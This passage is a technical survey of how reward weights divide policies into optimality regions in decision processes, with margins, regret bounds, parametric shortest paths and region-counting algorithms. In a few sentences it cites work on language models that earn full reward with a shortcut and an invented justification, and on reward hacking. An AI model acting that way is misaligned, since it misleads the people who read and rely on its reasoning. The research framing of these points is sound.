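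The same thing happens with general linear programs. A solver describes its solution by a basis, a list of the variables in use, and several bases can describe the same solution. *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data* (2026) points out that a margin computed from one basis is then only a lower bound on the true margin, because the solution may remain optimal under another basis. The paper adds that shortest-path problems generally have solutions with several bases. An engineer who relies on such a margin will sometimes worry about a change that does not affect the decision, but will not miss one that does.

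The action gap in a state is the numerator of the single-step formula for the best alternative action. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that a small change in the action values can change the policy only in states where this gap is small. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) uses a result that bounds how much a change in rewards can alter these values. If every reward changes by at most ε, the value of taking an action and then acting optimally changes by at most ε/(1 − γ). The best action can lose that much while an alternative gains that much, so the best action stays the same as long as the gap is larger than 2ε/(1 − γ).

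With γ = 0.9 and both weights equal to 1, staying is worth 10 and going is worth 9. Because the gap is 1, changing each reward by less than 0.05 can't make the agent leave. This guarantee can't be improved here, because if the reward for staying falls by 0.05 and all the others rise by 0.05, including the reward for the step of going itself, both options are worth 9.5. The guarantee weakens as the agent looks further ahead. With γ = 0.99, a gap of 1 guarantees the same behavior only for reward changes smaller than 0.005.

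### Small margins, large changes and large losses

Calling a system "sensitive" to its weights can mean that a small change in the weights is enough to change its behavior, that its behavior changes a lot when it does change, or that using the wrong weights loses a lot of value. A system can have one of these properties without the others.

The guinea pig with a hay weight of 0.62 has a small margin, and crossing the boundary changes its diet from all hay to equal amounts of hay and carrot. But choosing the wrong side near the boundary loses very little value. In Luo and Pappas's sensor problem, crossing a boundary changes the waiting time by only one step, so even a sensor with a small margin would behave much as before. In the maze with only locations 1 and 2, Chester, who likes only hay, is far from the boundary, since his hay weight would have to fall from 1 to 0.5. But an experimenter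 who mistook him for Milo, who likes only carrot, would send him to location 2, where he would get nothing he values.

Under the margin formula, for a given lead in value, the more two policies differ in their feature expectations, the smaller the change in weights that makes them tie. The margin is therefore likely to be small when a designer is choosing between two very different plans of nearly equal value.

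### How much value the wrong weights can lose

Let w* be the true weights and w the weights someone actually uses. Let π be optimal under w, and π* optimal under w*. The regret is the value lost, under the true weights, by following π:

regret = w*·(μ(π*) − μ(π)).

*Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues, 2019) studies the same quantity for problems in which a model predicts the coefficients of an objective and a solver then optimizes that objective. For example, a navigation program predicts travel times and then picks a route.

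Under the weights in use, π has a lead over π* of w·(μ(π) − μ(π*)). Adding this lead to the regret gives

regret + lead = (w* − w)·(μ(π*) − μ(π)).

The lead can't be negative, because π is optimal under w. The regret is therefore at most the right-hand side. A dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so

regret ≤ |w* − w| · |μ(π*) − μ(π)|.

Suppose a guinea pig's true hay weight is 0.58 and the experimenter uses 0.62. The error in the weight vector has length 0.057, and the feature expectations of locations 1 and 3 differ by 0.72, so the regret is at most 0.041. The actual regret is 0.02, since the animal values location 3 at 0.60 and location 1 at 0.58. Most of the gap between the bound and the actual regret comes from location 1's lead of 0.02 under the wrong weights, because an error causes regret only after it has cancelled that lead. Although the regret is small,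 choosing location 1 instead of location 3 reduces the amount of carrot in the diet from 0.6 to 0.

The second factor in the bound can be large in long problems. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1 at each step and γ = 0.99, its discounted total can reach 100. An error of 0.01 in its weight can then cause a loss of up to 1, the same as missing one full step of a feature with a weight of 1.

El Balghiti and colleagues note that the loss may be discontinuous in the predicted weights. This is consistent with the bound, which depends on the total error. Suppose Milo's true hay weight is 0. If the experimenter estimates it at 0.59, Milo goes to location 3, which he values at 0.6. If the estimate is 0.61, he goes to location 1, which is worth nothing to him. The extra error of 0.02 lowers the value he gets by 0.6, but the estimate was already far from the true weight before it crossed the boundary.

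Nguyen and colleagues warn that large prediction errors may leave a decision unchanged, while small ones near a boundary can make it much worse. The first claim is true of any wide region. The second holds only if the small error adds to a larger one or if the policies on either side of the boundary have very different feature totals. Otherwise, the mistake loses little reward under the true weights.

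### Are changes at a boundary harmless?

If the features measure everything that matters, I think designers needn't worry about boundaries. When a small error in the weights changes which policy is optimal, the two policies are nearly tied, so following the wrong one loses little reward. If the error is large, the problem is the weights themselves.

But the bound covers only what the features measure. Suppose location 1 is next to an open door, and an animal that feeds there has a 1 in 20 chance of escaping. Neither feature records this. When the hay weight rises from 0.59 to 0.61, the value of the best choice rises by 0.01, while the chance of escape goes from zero to 5%. In general, the loss from a flip that the features measure shrinks to zero as the true weights approach the boundary, but any loss in an omitted quantity that a person cares about does not shrink, because it depends only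 on how the two policies differ.

The omitted quantity may also be another party's interest. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) studies a leader who adjusts a follower's reward to influence its behavior. If two policies are equally good for the follower, the leader may still lose a great deal when the follower switches from one to the other.

Xu applies similar reasoning to language models. If training rewards only the correctness of the final answer, a sound derivation and a shortcut with an invented justification earn the same reward. The choice between them then depends on something the reward does not measure, although the choice matters a great deal to anyone who reads the reasoning. Xu argues that in such cases a small extra reward can break the tie in favor of the behavior the designer wants.

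### Choosing a reward in the interior of a region

A designer who wants a system to follow a particular policy can try to keep the reward away from the boundaries. Suppose an experimenter wants the guinea pig with a hay weight of 0.62 to go to location 3, where there is a camera. The animal values location 1 at 0.62 and location 3 at 0.60, so adding a treat worth 0.02 at location 3 produces a tie. This is the smallest treat that works if the animal breaks ties in favor of location 3, but it leaves no margin for error. If the animal values the treat at 0.019, it will go to location 1. A treat worth 0.10 gives location 3 a lead of 0.08, and the animal will still go there if it values the treat at only 0.03.

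Wu and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. Each of the follower's policies is optimal for a region of reward adjustments. They choose an adjustment in the interior of the region that serves the leader, and look for the one with the largest margin, meaning the largest shift in the reward that is certain not to change the follower's response. They measure a shift by adding up the absolute changes in the reward's entries, so the denominator of the margin formula becomes the largest entry of the difference in feature expectations. For the guinea pig without a treat, the margin is 0.02/0.6, or about 0.033, and the smallest shift that produces a tie is to raise the carrot weight by that amount and leave the hay weight unchanged.

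The method addresses three things the leader may not know about the follower. The first is how the follower breaks ties, which doesn't matter in the interior because there are no ties there. The second is how the follower perceives the adjustment. The margin limits how large a misperception can be without changing the response. The third is whether the follower optimizes perfectly. If the guinea pig settles for any location within 0.05 of the best, a treat worth 0.10 is enough, but a treat worth 0.05 is not, because it gives location 3 a lead of only 0.03.

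Wu and colleagues show that a robust solution exists under mild conditions. Some condition is necessary because a policy that is optimal only at ties has a region with no interior. They compute the solution with a mixed-integer linear program (a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers). In their numerical tests, the method was more robust than the standard approach and did not take significantly more computing time.

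The tests support the method for followers that fit the model, but the leader must know a lot about the follower to use it. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, Ma, Han and colleagues drop the assumption that the leader knows the follower's reward. They assume that the follower chooses each action with a probability that rises smoothly with the action's value, and the leader improves the incentive step by step as it observes the follower's responses. In their smallest example, the follower earns 1 at one destination and nothing at the other, and the leader can pay it to choose the second. A perfect optimizer would switch at a payment of exactly 1. Under their model, the follower chooses the second destination about 27% of the time at a payment of 0.9 and about 73% of the time at 1.1, so there is no sharp boundary for the leader to keep a distance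 from.

Hu and Tao (2026), in *Optimal Robust Subsidy Policies for Irrational Agent in Principal-Agent MDPs*, keep the sharp version but let the agent choose any policy whose total value is close enough to the best. They then look for the subsidies that guarantee the principal, who pays them, the highest return.

Besides giving a large margin, a central reward can limit the worst possible loss. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start from a set of rewards that all fit the available evidence and choose the reward that minimizes the largest possible loss over the set. They show that this reward may lie outside the set. For example, suppose an experimenter knows that a guinea pig is either Chester or Milo. Acting on the tastes of either one risks a loss of 1 if the animal is the other. Acting on Louis's tastes sends the animal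 to location 3, for a loss of 0.4 in either case, even though the animal is known not to be Louis. Unlike maximizing the margin, which protects one chosen behavior against errors, this approach may select a compromise that is not the best behavior for any candidate.

### Margins when the weights are estimates

Researchers who work on predicted costs call the margin the "distance to degeneracy", where a degenerate cost vector is one with several optimal decisions. *Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* (2023) uses this distance to decide when to collect more data. If a prediction is far from every boundary, a more accurate one would probably lead to the same decision, so more data is more useful for predictions close to a boundary.

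*Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) describes the corresponding test for a single decision. If all plausible cost vectors lie in one cone, they lead to the same decision, and more data cannot improve it. Suppose a feeding trial puts one guinea pig's hay weight between 0.65 and 0.95 and another's between 0.57 and 0.67. The experimenter knows much less about the first animal's tastes, but can be sure that it should go to location 1. The second animal's range includes the boundary at 0.6, so another trial might change the decision.

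A designer who has a lower and an upper limit for each uncertain weight only needs to check the combinations of these limits. These combinations are the corners of a box, and because regions are convex, a policy that is optimal at every corner is optimal everywhere inside the box. Three uncertain weights give eight corners, and ten give 1,024.

Such a certificate shows that the behavior would stay the same, not that it is good. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) compares a cautious training method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and measures the smallest change in reward that would reverse the advantage of an action. This radius was larger for PPO, which the paper attributes to PPO's sensitivity to large reward signals. But as noise in the human feedback increased, PPO's safety violations varied more from run to run, while the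 cautious method remained stable. The difference in radius may partly reflect scale, since larger estimated values produce larger radii without making a policy safer. Even at a fixed scale, a harmful policy with a wide margin will stay the same after small corrections to the reward.

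## Proved limits on the number of regions

A problem with |S| states and |A| actions in each state has |A|^|S| deterministic policies, so the weights can't divide into more regions than that. A reward with a separate feature for each state-action pair can reach this limit. If the agent may start in any state, a reward of 1 for taking a given deterministic policy's action and 0 otherwise makes that policy the only optimal one, so every deterministic policy has its own region. Ten states with four actions each give 1,048,576 regions in a space of 40 weights.

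With two features, the number of regions is usually far smaller. Suppose the agent starts in one of ten states at random, takes one of four actions and stops. As the weight vector turns through a full circle, each action is best on at most one arc, so the best action in each state changes at most four times. Across the ten states there are at most 40 changes, and therefore at most 40 regions. Nearly all of the 1,048,576 policies combine actions that are never best at the same weights.

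This count assumes the agent stops after one action. When actions have later consequences, an action's value includes the value of the best continuation, which also depends on the weights. An action can then be best, stop being best, and become best again as a single weight rises, so two features may produce many more regions.

### Linear programs and shortest paths

Finding the best policy is a linear program with the reward weights in its objective, and the optimal solution of a linear program can change many times as the objective varies. *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues, 2025) describes a construction by Murty with one varying parameter, n variables and n/2 constraints. Covering the whole range of the parameter takes 2^(n/2) different solutions, or about a million for 40 variables. Murty varied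 the constraints, but linear programming duality, which exchanges the roles of constraints and objective, gives the same number when only the objective varies. This doesn't prove that decision problems can have as many regions, because their linear programs have a special form that Murty's may not have.

Shortest-path problems are a closer match, because each one is a deterministic decision process. The vertices of the graph are the states, the edges leaving a vertex are the actions available there, and the reward for crossing an edge is minus its cost. If every edge has a time in minutes and a toll in euros, and a driver minimizes minutes plus λ times euros, then λ is a reward weight. Sriraman, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Shortest Paths in a Linearly Interpolated Graph*, use the weights 1 − λ and λ instead, so that the two sum to 1 as in the guinea pig maze. (Shortest-path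 problems have no discounting. If the agent always reaches a given vertex at the same step, dividing the features at step t by γ^t cancels the discount, and waiting steps can make the routes equally long.)

In 1983, Patricia Carstensen proved that the shortest path between two vertices of an n-vertex graph can change n^Ω(log n) times as λ varies. For large n, the exponent Ω(log n) is at least some constant times log n, so the number of changes can eventually exceed any fixed power of n. Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues note in *Two-Phase Algorithms for the Parametric Shortest Path Problem* (2010) that Carstensen's example uses only positive costs and nonnegative values of λ, so the result doesn't depend on treating tolls as desirable. Daniel Gusfield proved an upper bound of n^(log n + O(1)), where O(1) is a term that never exceeds some constant. This bound grows more slowly than 2^n,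 although Nemesch and colleagues loosely call the growth in the number of changes exponential.

Road networks are nearly planar, meaning that they can be drawn on a map with few crossings. Evdokia Nikolova conjectured in 2009 that in planar graphs the number of changes is at most polynomial in n. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan (2019), in *Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs*, disproved this by showing that the n^Ω(log n) lower bound holds for planar graphs and even for square grids. The bound therefore also applies to the grid worlds that researchers often use as test problems.

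### How one choice can multiply another

A small example shows how the regions multiply. A driver crosses a river by one of three bridges and then takes either the motorway or a back road. The north bridge takes 10 minutes to reach and cross and costs €2, the middle one takes 11 minutes and costs €1, and the south one takes 13 minutes and is free. The motorway takes 10 minutes from any bridge and costs €10. The back road is free and takes 37 minutes from the north bridge, 40 from the middle one and 43 from the south one.

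| Bridge | Road | Minutes | Tolls | Best when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | Motorway | 20 | €12 | below 1 |
| Middle | Motorway | 21 | €11 | 1 to 2 |
| South | Motorway | 23 | €10 | 2 to 3 |
| North | Back road | 47 | €2 | 3 to 4 |
| Middle | Back road | 51 | €1 | 4 to 5 |
| South | Back road | 56 | €0 | above 5 |

All six routes are best for some λ. As tolls matter more, the driver moves from the north bridge to the south bridge, returns to the north bridge on switching to the back road, and then moves to the south bridge again. At λ = 3, giving tolls slightly more weight makes the driver switch from a free bridge to one that costs €2. Total tolls still fall, from €10 to €2, as they must when only their weight rises.

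If the back road took 40 minutes from every bridge, the two choices would be independent. The driver would change bridges at λ = 1 and λ = 2 and change roads at λ = 3. The changes in each choice would add, giving three changes and four regions. In the example, each step south adds three minutes to the back road, which raises the thresholds for changing bridges on that road from 1 and 2 to 4 and 5. As λ changes, the driver therefore uses each of the three bridges with each of the two roads, and the numbers of options multiply to give six regions.

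Gajjar and Radhakrishnan's proof, which builds on the work of Carstensen and of Mulmuley and Shah, repeats this trick. It starts with a graph whose shortest path changes at certain values of λ, and stretches the intervals between those values to make room for more changes. It then adds a set of links in front of the graph, which act as the bridges. Links to later entrances are longer at λ = 0 but shorten faster as λ rises, so the best link moves from one entrance to the next. Each time λ enters a new interval of the original graph, the routes through later entrances become longer and the best link goes back to an early one, so every original interval splits into n new ones.

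The step can be repeated only if the enlarged graph also has several entrances whose relative costs depend on λ in the right way. Two more copies of the old graph, one of them mirrored, provide these entrances. Each round therefore roughly triples the size of the graph and multiplies the number of intervals by n. After log₂ n rounds, there are about n^(log₂ n) intervals but at most 6n^8 vertices.

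The links cross one another, so the graph is not yet planar. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan put a new vertex at each crossing, which lets a traveler turn from one link onto another. To discourage such turns, they make each link's cost grow with roughly the square of its slope. A route that alternates between steep and shallow pieces then costs more than the straight link between the same two points.

### Why the number can't be larger still

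Gusfield's upper bound comes from cutting paths in half. Let f(ℓ) be the largest possible number of different shortest paths between two vertices as λ varies, counting only paths with at most ℓ edges. Each path has a middle vertex, and both of its halves must be shortest for the current λ. A half that stops being the shortest never becomes the shortest again, so each half changes at most f(ℓ/2) − 1 times. At most 2f(ℓ/2) different shortest paths can therefore share a middle vertex, and with n vertices to choose from,

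f(ℓ) ≤ 2n · f(ℓ/2).

Only one path can consist of a single edge, so f(1) = 1. Getting from ℓ = n down to ℓ = 1 takes log n halvings, which gives

f(n) ≤ (2n)^(log n) = n^(log n + 1).

In a graph of 16 vertices with an edge from every vertex to every other, about 237 billion routes connect two given vertices without visiting any vertex twice. Under the bound, at most about a million of them can be shortest for some λ.

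The lower bound applies to decision processes in general, since deterministic ones are a special case. The upper bound does not, because it relies on every policy producing a single path with a middle vertex, and a policy can lead along many paths when outcomes are random.

With three features, each path is a point in three-dimensional space, and the supported paths are at corners of a polytope. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan halve the paths as before to get an upper bound of n^((log n)² + O(log n)). Their proof uses the fact that the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a three-dimensional polytope are within constant factors of each other, which is not true in higher dimensions. *An Upper Bound on the Number of Extreme Shortest Paths* (Barth, Funke and Proissl, 2022) extends the result to any fixed number k of features, with an exponent of order (log n)^(k−1).

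These bounds were much too high. *Shortest Paths with Linear Edge Weights* (Chillara, Gajjar and Raja, 2026) proved that the exponent of n is at most of order (k − 1)·log n, and that some graphs reach this order. The proof removes every second layer of vertices while preserving the necessary shortest paths, instead of splitting the graph in the middle. For four features and 1,024 vertices, the exponent falls from 1,000 to 30, ignoring constant factors. Each additional feature can still multiply the worst-case number of regions by n^Ω(log n).

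### Narrow regions on a bounded range

The lower bound implies that, even with two features, some problems have regions too narrow for any practical list of weights to distinguish. If a million regions divide a range of weights of length 1, at least one is no wider than a millionth. A designer who writes weights to three decimals has only 1,001 settings between 0 and 1, and would miss most of the million behaviors.

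This can happen on a small scale in the bridge example. Rescaling the driver's weights to sum to 1 makes the toll weight λ/(1 + λ) and puts the thresholds at 0.50, 0.67, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.83. A designer who tries toll weights in steps of 0.1 finds two routes, the north bridge with the back road and the middle bridge with the back road, only at 0.8, where they tie.

Missing a narrow region may raise the total cost only slightly, however. If the designer offers only the first and last routes in the table, the driver's total cost is never more than 6% above the best possible. Nemesch and colleagues describe a general result for problems with one varying parameter and nonnegative costs. If such a problem is easy to solve at each fixed value of the parameter, then for any tolerance there is a polynomial-size set of solutions that includes, for each value, a solution within that tolerance of the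 best. A problem can therefore have a huge number of regions even though a modest number of policies would be nearly optimal across all of them.

### What the worst cases require

The lower bounds show that some problems are difficult, but a typical problem need not be. Gajjar and Radhakrishnan's proof uses enormous graphs, with the number of vertices limited to 6n^8. With their settings, the guaranteed number of intervals first exceeds this limit at n = 512, when the limit is about 3 × 10^22. Much smaller graphs can have more regions than vertices (the bridge example has six regions and five vertices), but the theorem gives no useful lower bound for graphs of practical size.

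Carstensen's *Complexity of Some Parametric Integer and Network Programming Problems* gives an example in which n jobs are divided between two machines, and all 2^n divisions become optimal in turn as one parameter varies. The cost of running a job on the first machine doubles from each job to the next. Carstensen shows that some such exponential growth is generally necessary for so many changes, because small whole-number costs allow few.

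The same reasoning limits the number of regions in many simple grid worlds. Suppose a robot's moves always succeed, it takes at most 100 steps, there is no discounting, and one feature counts muddy cells. The mud total is then a whole number from 0 to 100. If a designer raises the penalty for mud and leaves the other weights alone, each new optimal route has less mud than the last, so the weights pass through at most 101 regions, however many routes the grid contains. Discounting or random moves can give the total many more possible values, and then this limit no longer holds.

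Some networks cannot reach the worst case, whatever their costs. A series-parallel graph is built by joining smaller graphs end to end or side by side. Nemesch and colleagues report that the shortest path in such a graph changes at most m − 1 times, where m is the number of edges. The bridge example is a series-parallel graph with nine edges, and its shortest path changes five times. Chakraborty and colleagues describe another easy case, in which the parameter either does not affect an edge's cost or lowers it at one common rate. Covering every parameter value then takes at most on the order of n² different sets of shortest paths from each starting vertex to all the others. Neither these limits nor the worst cases give the number of regions in an ordinary problem, so researchers have to count them by computer.

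## Computing the regions: algorithms, counts and sizes

The simplest way to map the regions is to solve the problem at many weight vectors and record which policies are optimal. But this can't prove that the map is complete, because a narrow region may lie between the weights tried. Several algorithms instead find every supported policy (one that is optimal for at least one allowed weight vector) and stop when none are left.

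### Backing up sets of vectors

Value iteration, a standard method for a single weight vector, stores one number per state, an estimate of the best value the agent can obtain from there. In each round, the algorithm updates each state's number by computing, for every action, the immediate reward plus γ times the expected number at the next state, and keeping the highest result.

Barrett and Narayanan replace each number with a set of feature vectors. Their convex hull value iteration updates a state as follows:

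1. For each action, multiply every vector in the next state's set by γ and add the features the action produces now.
2. If the action has several possible next states, pick one vector from each of their sets and average them by probability. Do this for every combination.
3. Pool the results for all actions and keep only the corners of their convex hull.

The last step keeps only the vectors that are the unique best for some weights. For any fixed weights, the best value in each set updates each round exactly as it would in ordinary value iteration, so the method converges just as quickly.

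In the stay-or-go problem with γ = 0.9 and positive weights, suppose every set starts with only (0, 0). After two rounds, the first room's set contains (1.9, 0) for staying and (0, 0.9) for going. In the third round, staying throughout gives (2.71, 0), going at once gives (0, 1.71), and staying for one step before going gives (1, 0.81). The last vector is below the line between the other two, so the algorithm drops it. The two remaining vectors approach (10, 0) and (0, 9), the feature expectations of the two policies.

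Most of the computation goes into averaging the sets. If an action can lead to two states with 100 vectors each, the algorithm must calculate and prune 10,000 combinations. Barrett and Narayanan estimate that, with n vectors per set and d features, each update can take on the order of n^(2⌊d/2⌋) times as long as an ordinary one, where ⌊d/2⌋ is d/2 rounded down. For 100 vectors, this factor is 10^8 with four features and 10^12 with six. They considered five or fewer features manageable and noted that few problems studied at the time had more.

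They also suggest two ways to save work. If the designer rules out negative weights, the algorithm needs only part of each hull, and each such restriction roughly halves the work. The algorithm can also record why it kept or dropped each vector. For a vector it kept, the record is a weight vector under which that vector is best. Checking these records in the next round takes less time than rebuilding the hull.

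Once the sets are computed, the agent can use them to look up its new best action when the weights change, without solving the problem again. An observer can also use them to narrow down the agent's weights, since each action the agent takes rules out the weights under which another action would have been better.

### Looking for a witness

In a partially observable decision problem, the agent doesn't know the current state and assigns a probability to each possibility. The value of a fixed plan is linear in these probabilities, just as the value of a policy is linear in the weights. Methods for one kind of problem therefore often work for the other. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, adapt an algorithm for partially observable problems called Witness. Their version, πWitness, builds a list of supported policies:

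1. Solve the problem for any allowed reward and put the optimal policy on the list.
2. Take a policy from the list and consider one deviation from it, in which the agent takes a different action once and then follows the policy.
3. Use a linear program to look for an allowed reward under which this deviation is better than every policy on the list. Such a reward is a "witness" that the list is incomplete.
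4. If there is a witness, solve the problem for that reward, add the optimal policy to the list, and test the same deviation again. Otherwise, test the next deviation.
5. Stop when no deviation from any listed policy has a witness.

The list is then complete. If it lacked a policy that beats all the listed ones under some weights, the best listed policy under those weights would not be optimal, and some single deviation would improve on it. That deviation would also beat the rest of the list, so the algorithm would have found a witness.

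In the guinea pig maze, suppose the algorithm starts with equal weights on hay and carrot and lists location 3. It then tests location 1, whose lead over location 3 is h − 0.6. This lead is largest at h = 1, so that weight is a witness and location 1 joins the list. Location 2 joins in the same way, with h = 0 as the witness. For location 4, the linear program gives h = 0.6 as the most favorable weight, but location 4 is still 0.02 behind the listed locations there. It therefore has no witness, and the algorithm stops with three policies.

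The running time is polynomial in the number of states, actions and supported policies. But each linear program compares a deviation with every policy found so far, so later programs are larger. With thousands of supported policies, the later steps become slow.

### Crossing from one region to the next

Oh and Kim avoid these comparisons by using the Bellman inequalities, which describe a policy's region without reference to the other policies on the list. Their geometric traversal algorithm solves the problem once and derives the inequalities for the optimal policy. For each inequality, a linear program searches for a reward that violates it slightly but satisfies all the others. If there is one, the algorithm solves the problem for that reward. It adds any new policy to the list and explores that policy's region in the same way.

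Suppose the search in the maze starts at h = 0.2, where location 2 is best. Location 2 beats location 3 when h is below 0.4, location 4 when h is below about 0.46, and location 1 when h is below 0.5. To cross the boundary with location 3, the linear program must find an h slightly above 0.4 but below about 0.46. It may return 0.41, where location 3 is best. Crossing the boundary with location 4 would require an h above about 0.46 and below 0.4, which is impossible, so location 4 is not a neighbor of location 2. From location 3, the search crosses into the region of location 1 at h = 0.6.

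The user must choose how far beyond a boundary the new reward should be. A step of 0.01 works here. A step of 0.1 would require h to be at least 0.5 and at most 0.46, which is impossible, so the search would end after finding only location 2. In a larger problem, too long a step can also miss narrow regions without any sign of the error.

If the steps are short enough, the search can reach every region. To see this, pick a weight vector inside each of two regions and move along the straight line between them. If the allowed weights form a convex set, the line never leaves it. The line passes through a chain of regions in which each shares a boundary with the next. (If it happens to pass through a point where several boundaries meet, moving one end slightly avoids that point.)

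Oh and Kim also propose an approximate version that follows such lines directly. It picks a random reward and a random direction, calculates where the line leaves the current region, solves the problem just beyond that point, and continues to the end of the line before starting another. This version needs no linear programs to find the next region, but it may miss some regions.

### Changing one action at a time

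Neighboring corners of the achievable set almost always belong to policies that differ in one state. Li and colleagues use this fact to search among policies instead of among weights. They solve the problem once, for an arbitrary set of positive weights, and put the optimal policy in a queue. For each policy in the queue, the algorithm then

1. evaluates every policy that differs from it in one state,
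2. discards those that do no better than another on any feature and worse on at least one,
3. builds the convex hull of the remaining points and the current one, and
4. keeps the faces that touch the current point and are optimal for some positive weights, adding their other corners to the queue.

The third step is enough because this small hull has the same faces around the current point as the whole achievable set, counting only faces that are optimal for some positive weights. Li and colleagues prove this, and also prove that every corner optimal for positive weights has at least one neighbor of the same kind. The neighbor result alone would still allow two separate groups of corners. The straight-line argument rules that out, because the line segment between two positive weight vectors contains only positive weights.

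In the maze, the search might start at location 3 and evaluate the other three locations. The hull is the triangle with corners at locations 1, 2 and 3, and location 4 is inside it. The edge from location 3 to location 1 is perpendicular to the weights (0.6, 0.4), and the edge from location 3 to location 2 is perpendicular to (0.4, 0.6). Both pairs of weights are positive, so the search adds locations 1 and 2 to its queue. The guinea pig's choice changes at these same weights, so the edges give the region boundaries without extra computation. The edge between locations 1 and 2 is best only for negative weights, so the search skips it.

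Exact ties can cause errors in a program that expects every policy in its queue to be a corner. In the earlier example of two identical rooms, a policy that stays in one room and leaves the other is in the middle of an edge, so the program might count it as an extra region or fail to continue past it.

Luo and Pappas extend the geometry from discounted totals to long-run average costs. They assume that, under every policy, the system eventually settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, so the average doesn't depend on the starting state. In their sensor problem, the optimal policies differ only in the waiting time, so the search has to check only two of each policy's many neighbors, those that wait one step less or one step more. The whole sequence of optimal policies can be computed from the sensor's average error and transmission rate at each waiting time, without solving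 any decision problems.

### Which method is cheapest?

The table compares the three list-building methods on a problem with 64 states and five actions per state.

| Method | Work per supported policy | Number of times it solves the full problem |
|---|---|---|
| πWitness | About 320 linear programs, each with a constraint for every policy found so far | Once per supported policy |
| Geometric traversal | Up to 320 linear programs, each with at most about 320 constraints | Once per boundary crossing |
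| One-action neighbor search | 256 policy evaluations and one small convex hull | Once |

With 10,000 supported policies, both πWitness and geometric traversal may need about three million linear programs. Those in πWitness eventually have 10,000 constraints each, while those in geometric traversal stay the same size, so Oh and Kim's running time grows only in proportion to the number of supported policies. Convex hull value iteration doesn't fit in the table because it updates all the policies together. It is the simplest to explain, but the computation it needs grows fastest with the number of features.

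Li and colleagues compare their search with optimistic linear support, a method that solves the full problem at selected weights. In the maze, it would first solve the problem at h = 0 and h = 1, finding locations 2 and 1. Their values are equal at h = 0.5, so it solves the problem there next and finds location 3. The new crossings are at 0.4 and 0.6. Solving at these weights brings no improvement, so the list is complete after five solutions. Checking only the crossings is enough because the best value is convex in the weights, while the value of each known policy is linear. The gap between them is therefore largest at the ends of the interval where that policy is the best one known. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) uses this method to build, in finitely many steps, a set of policies that an agent can combine to solve any task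 with a linear reward.

In tests with four features and five or eight states, the running time of optimistic linear support rose steeply as the problems grew, while that of the neighbor search stayed manageable. Li and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the number of full solutions, since solving a decision problem takes longer than evaluating one policy. But their search evaluates every one-action change, and the number of these changes grows with the number of states. With 64 states and five actions, it replaces one full solution with 256 evaluations. Policy iteration, a common way to solve decision problems, often needs only a few evaluations, so the neighbor search may not be faster on problems with many states and few supported policies.

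Yang describes a related method for any number of features and for both positive and negative weights. It builds the convex hull of the outcomes found so far, then solves the problem with weights perpendicular to each face. If the solution is beyond the face, the hull grows. The list of corners is complete when no face can move outward. The guaranteed running time is exponential in the number of corners, because a hull can have very many faces to check.

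Any method that lists the regions needs at least enough time to write them all down, and in the worst cases the number of regions is enormous. For this reason, *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) does not compute the full set of trade-offs, which it describes as practical only when there are very few objectives.

### How many regions random problems have

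Regan and Boutilier counted supported policies in randomly generated problems, 20 of each size. Several on/off variables describe each state, and each action leads to one of two randomly chosen next states. The reward is a sum of terms, one for each of a few variables. Each reward number can lie anywhere in a randomly placed interval, so the counts exclude policies that are optimal only for weights outside these intervals.

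When the reward depended on two variables, increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 raised the mean number of supported policies only from 3.5 to 11.3. Adding variables to the reward had a much larger effect. The next table gives the results for 64 states.

| Variables in the reward | Dimension reported | Mean number of supported policies | Standard deviation | Mean running time of πWitness |
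|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.05 | 0.9 | 1.1 seconds |
| 2 | 4 | 10.2 | 10.1 | 4.6 seconds |
| 3 | 6 | 760 | 707 | 20 minutes |
| 4 | 8 | 6,116 | 5,514 | 22 hours |

Regan and Boutilier call the reward in the experiment with 4 to 64 states two-dimensional, but in the table they count two dimensions for each variable, one for "on" and one for "off", so the same kind of reward has dimension 4. This explains why the two experiments give similar means, 11.3 and 10.2, at 64 states.

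Even the smaller count of dimensions describes the problem well because, as in the earlier example of on-road and off-road weights, only the difference between a variable's two reward numbers affects which policy is best. With one variable, only the sign of that difference matters, so there can be at most two regions. The mean of 2.05 slightly exceeds this limit, perhaps because the program counted a few policies that differ only through rounding.

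Oh and Kim followed the same set-up with five actions per state and 5 to 10 random problems of each size. They found a mean of 30.5 supported policies with 16 states and a two-dimensional reward. With a three-dimensional reward, the mean was 716 for 32 states and 1,252 for 64. With a four-dimensional reward, it was 10,697 for 64 states.

Oh and Kim probably count one dimension per variable, which would explain the apparent conflict with the earlier study's finding of only 10.2 policies with 64 states and dimension 4. If so, their 1,252 and 10,697 should be compared with 760 and 6,116, which are of the same order. Much of the remaining difference could be due to chance, since the counts vary widely between random problems. The counting rules may also differ, because Oh and Kim's inequalities require a policy to be optimal from every state.

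Both studies found that the number of reward variables matters far more than the number of states. A problem with 64 states and five actions has about 5 × 10^44 deterministic policies, so even 10,697 supported policies are a tiny fraction. This no longer holds when every state-action pair has its own reward. Regan and Boutilier generated problems of that kind with only three to seven states, and some had more than 1,000 supported policies.

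The running times come from computers and software of around 2010, so only how they grow is still informative, but the counts don't depend on the computer. Oh and Kim report that geometric traversal was orders of magnitude faster than πWitness on their larger problems.

Many regions seem to matter little in practice. For 64 states and four dimensions, Oh and Kim's random lines found about 840 of the 10,697 policies in about half a minute. Those policies were enough to bring the relative error in a minimax regret calculation below 1%. Random lines are more likely to cross wide regions than narrow ones, so the policies they miss mostly have narrow regions.

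### Six regions in a resource-gathering task

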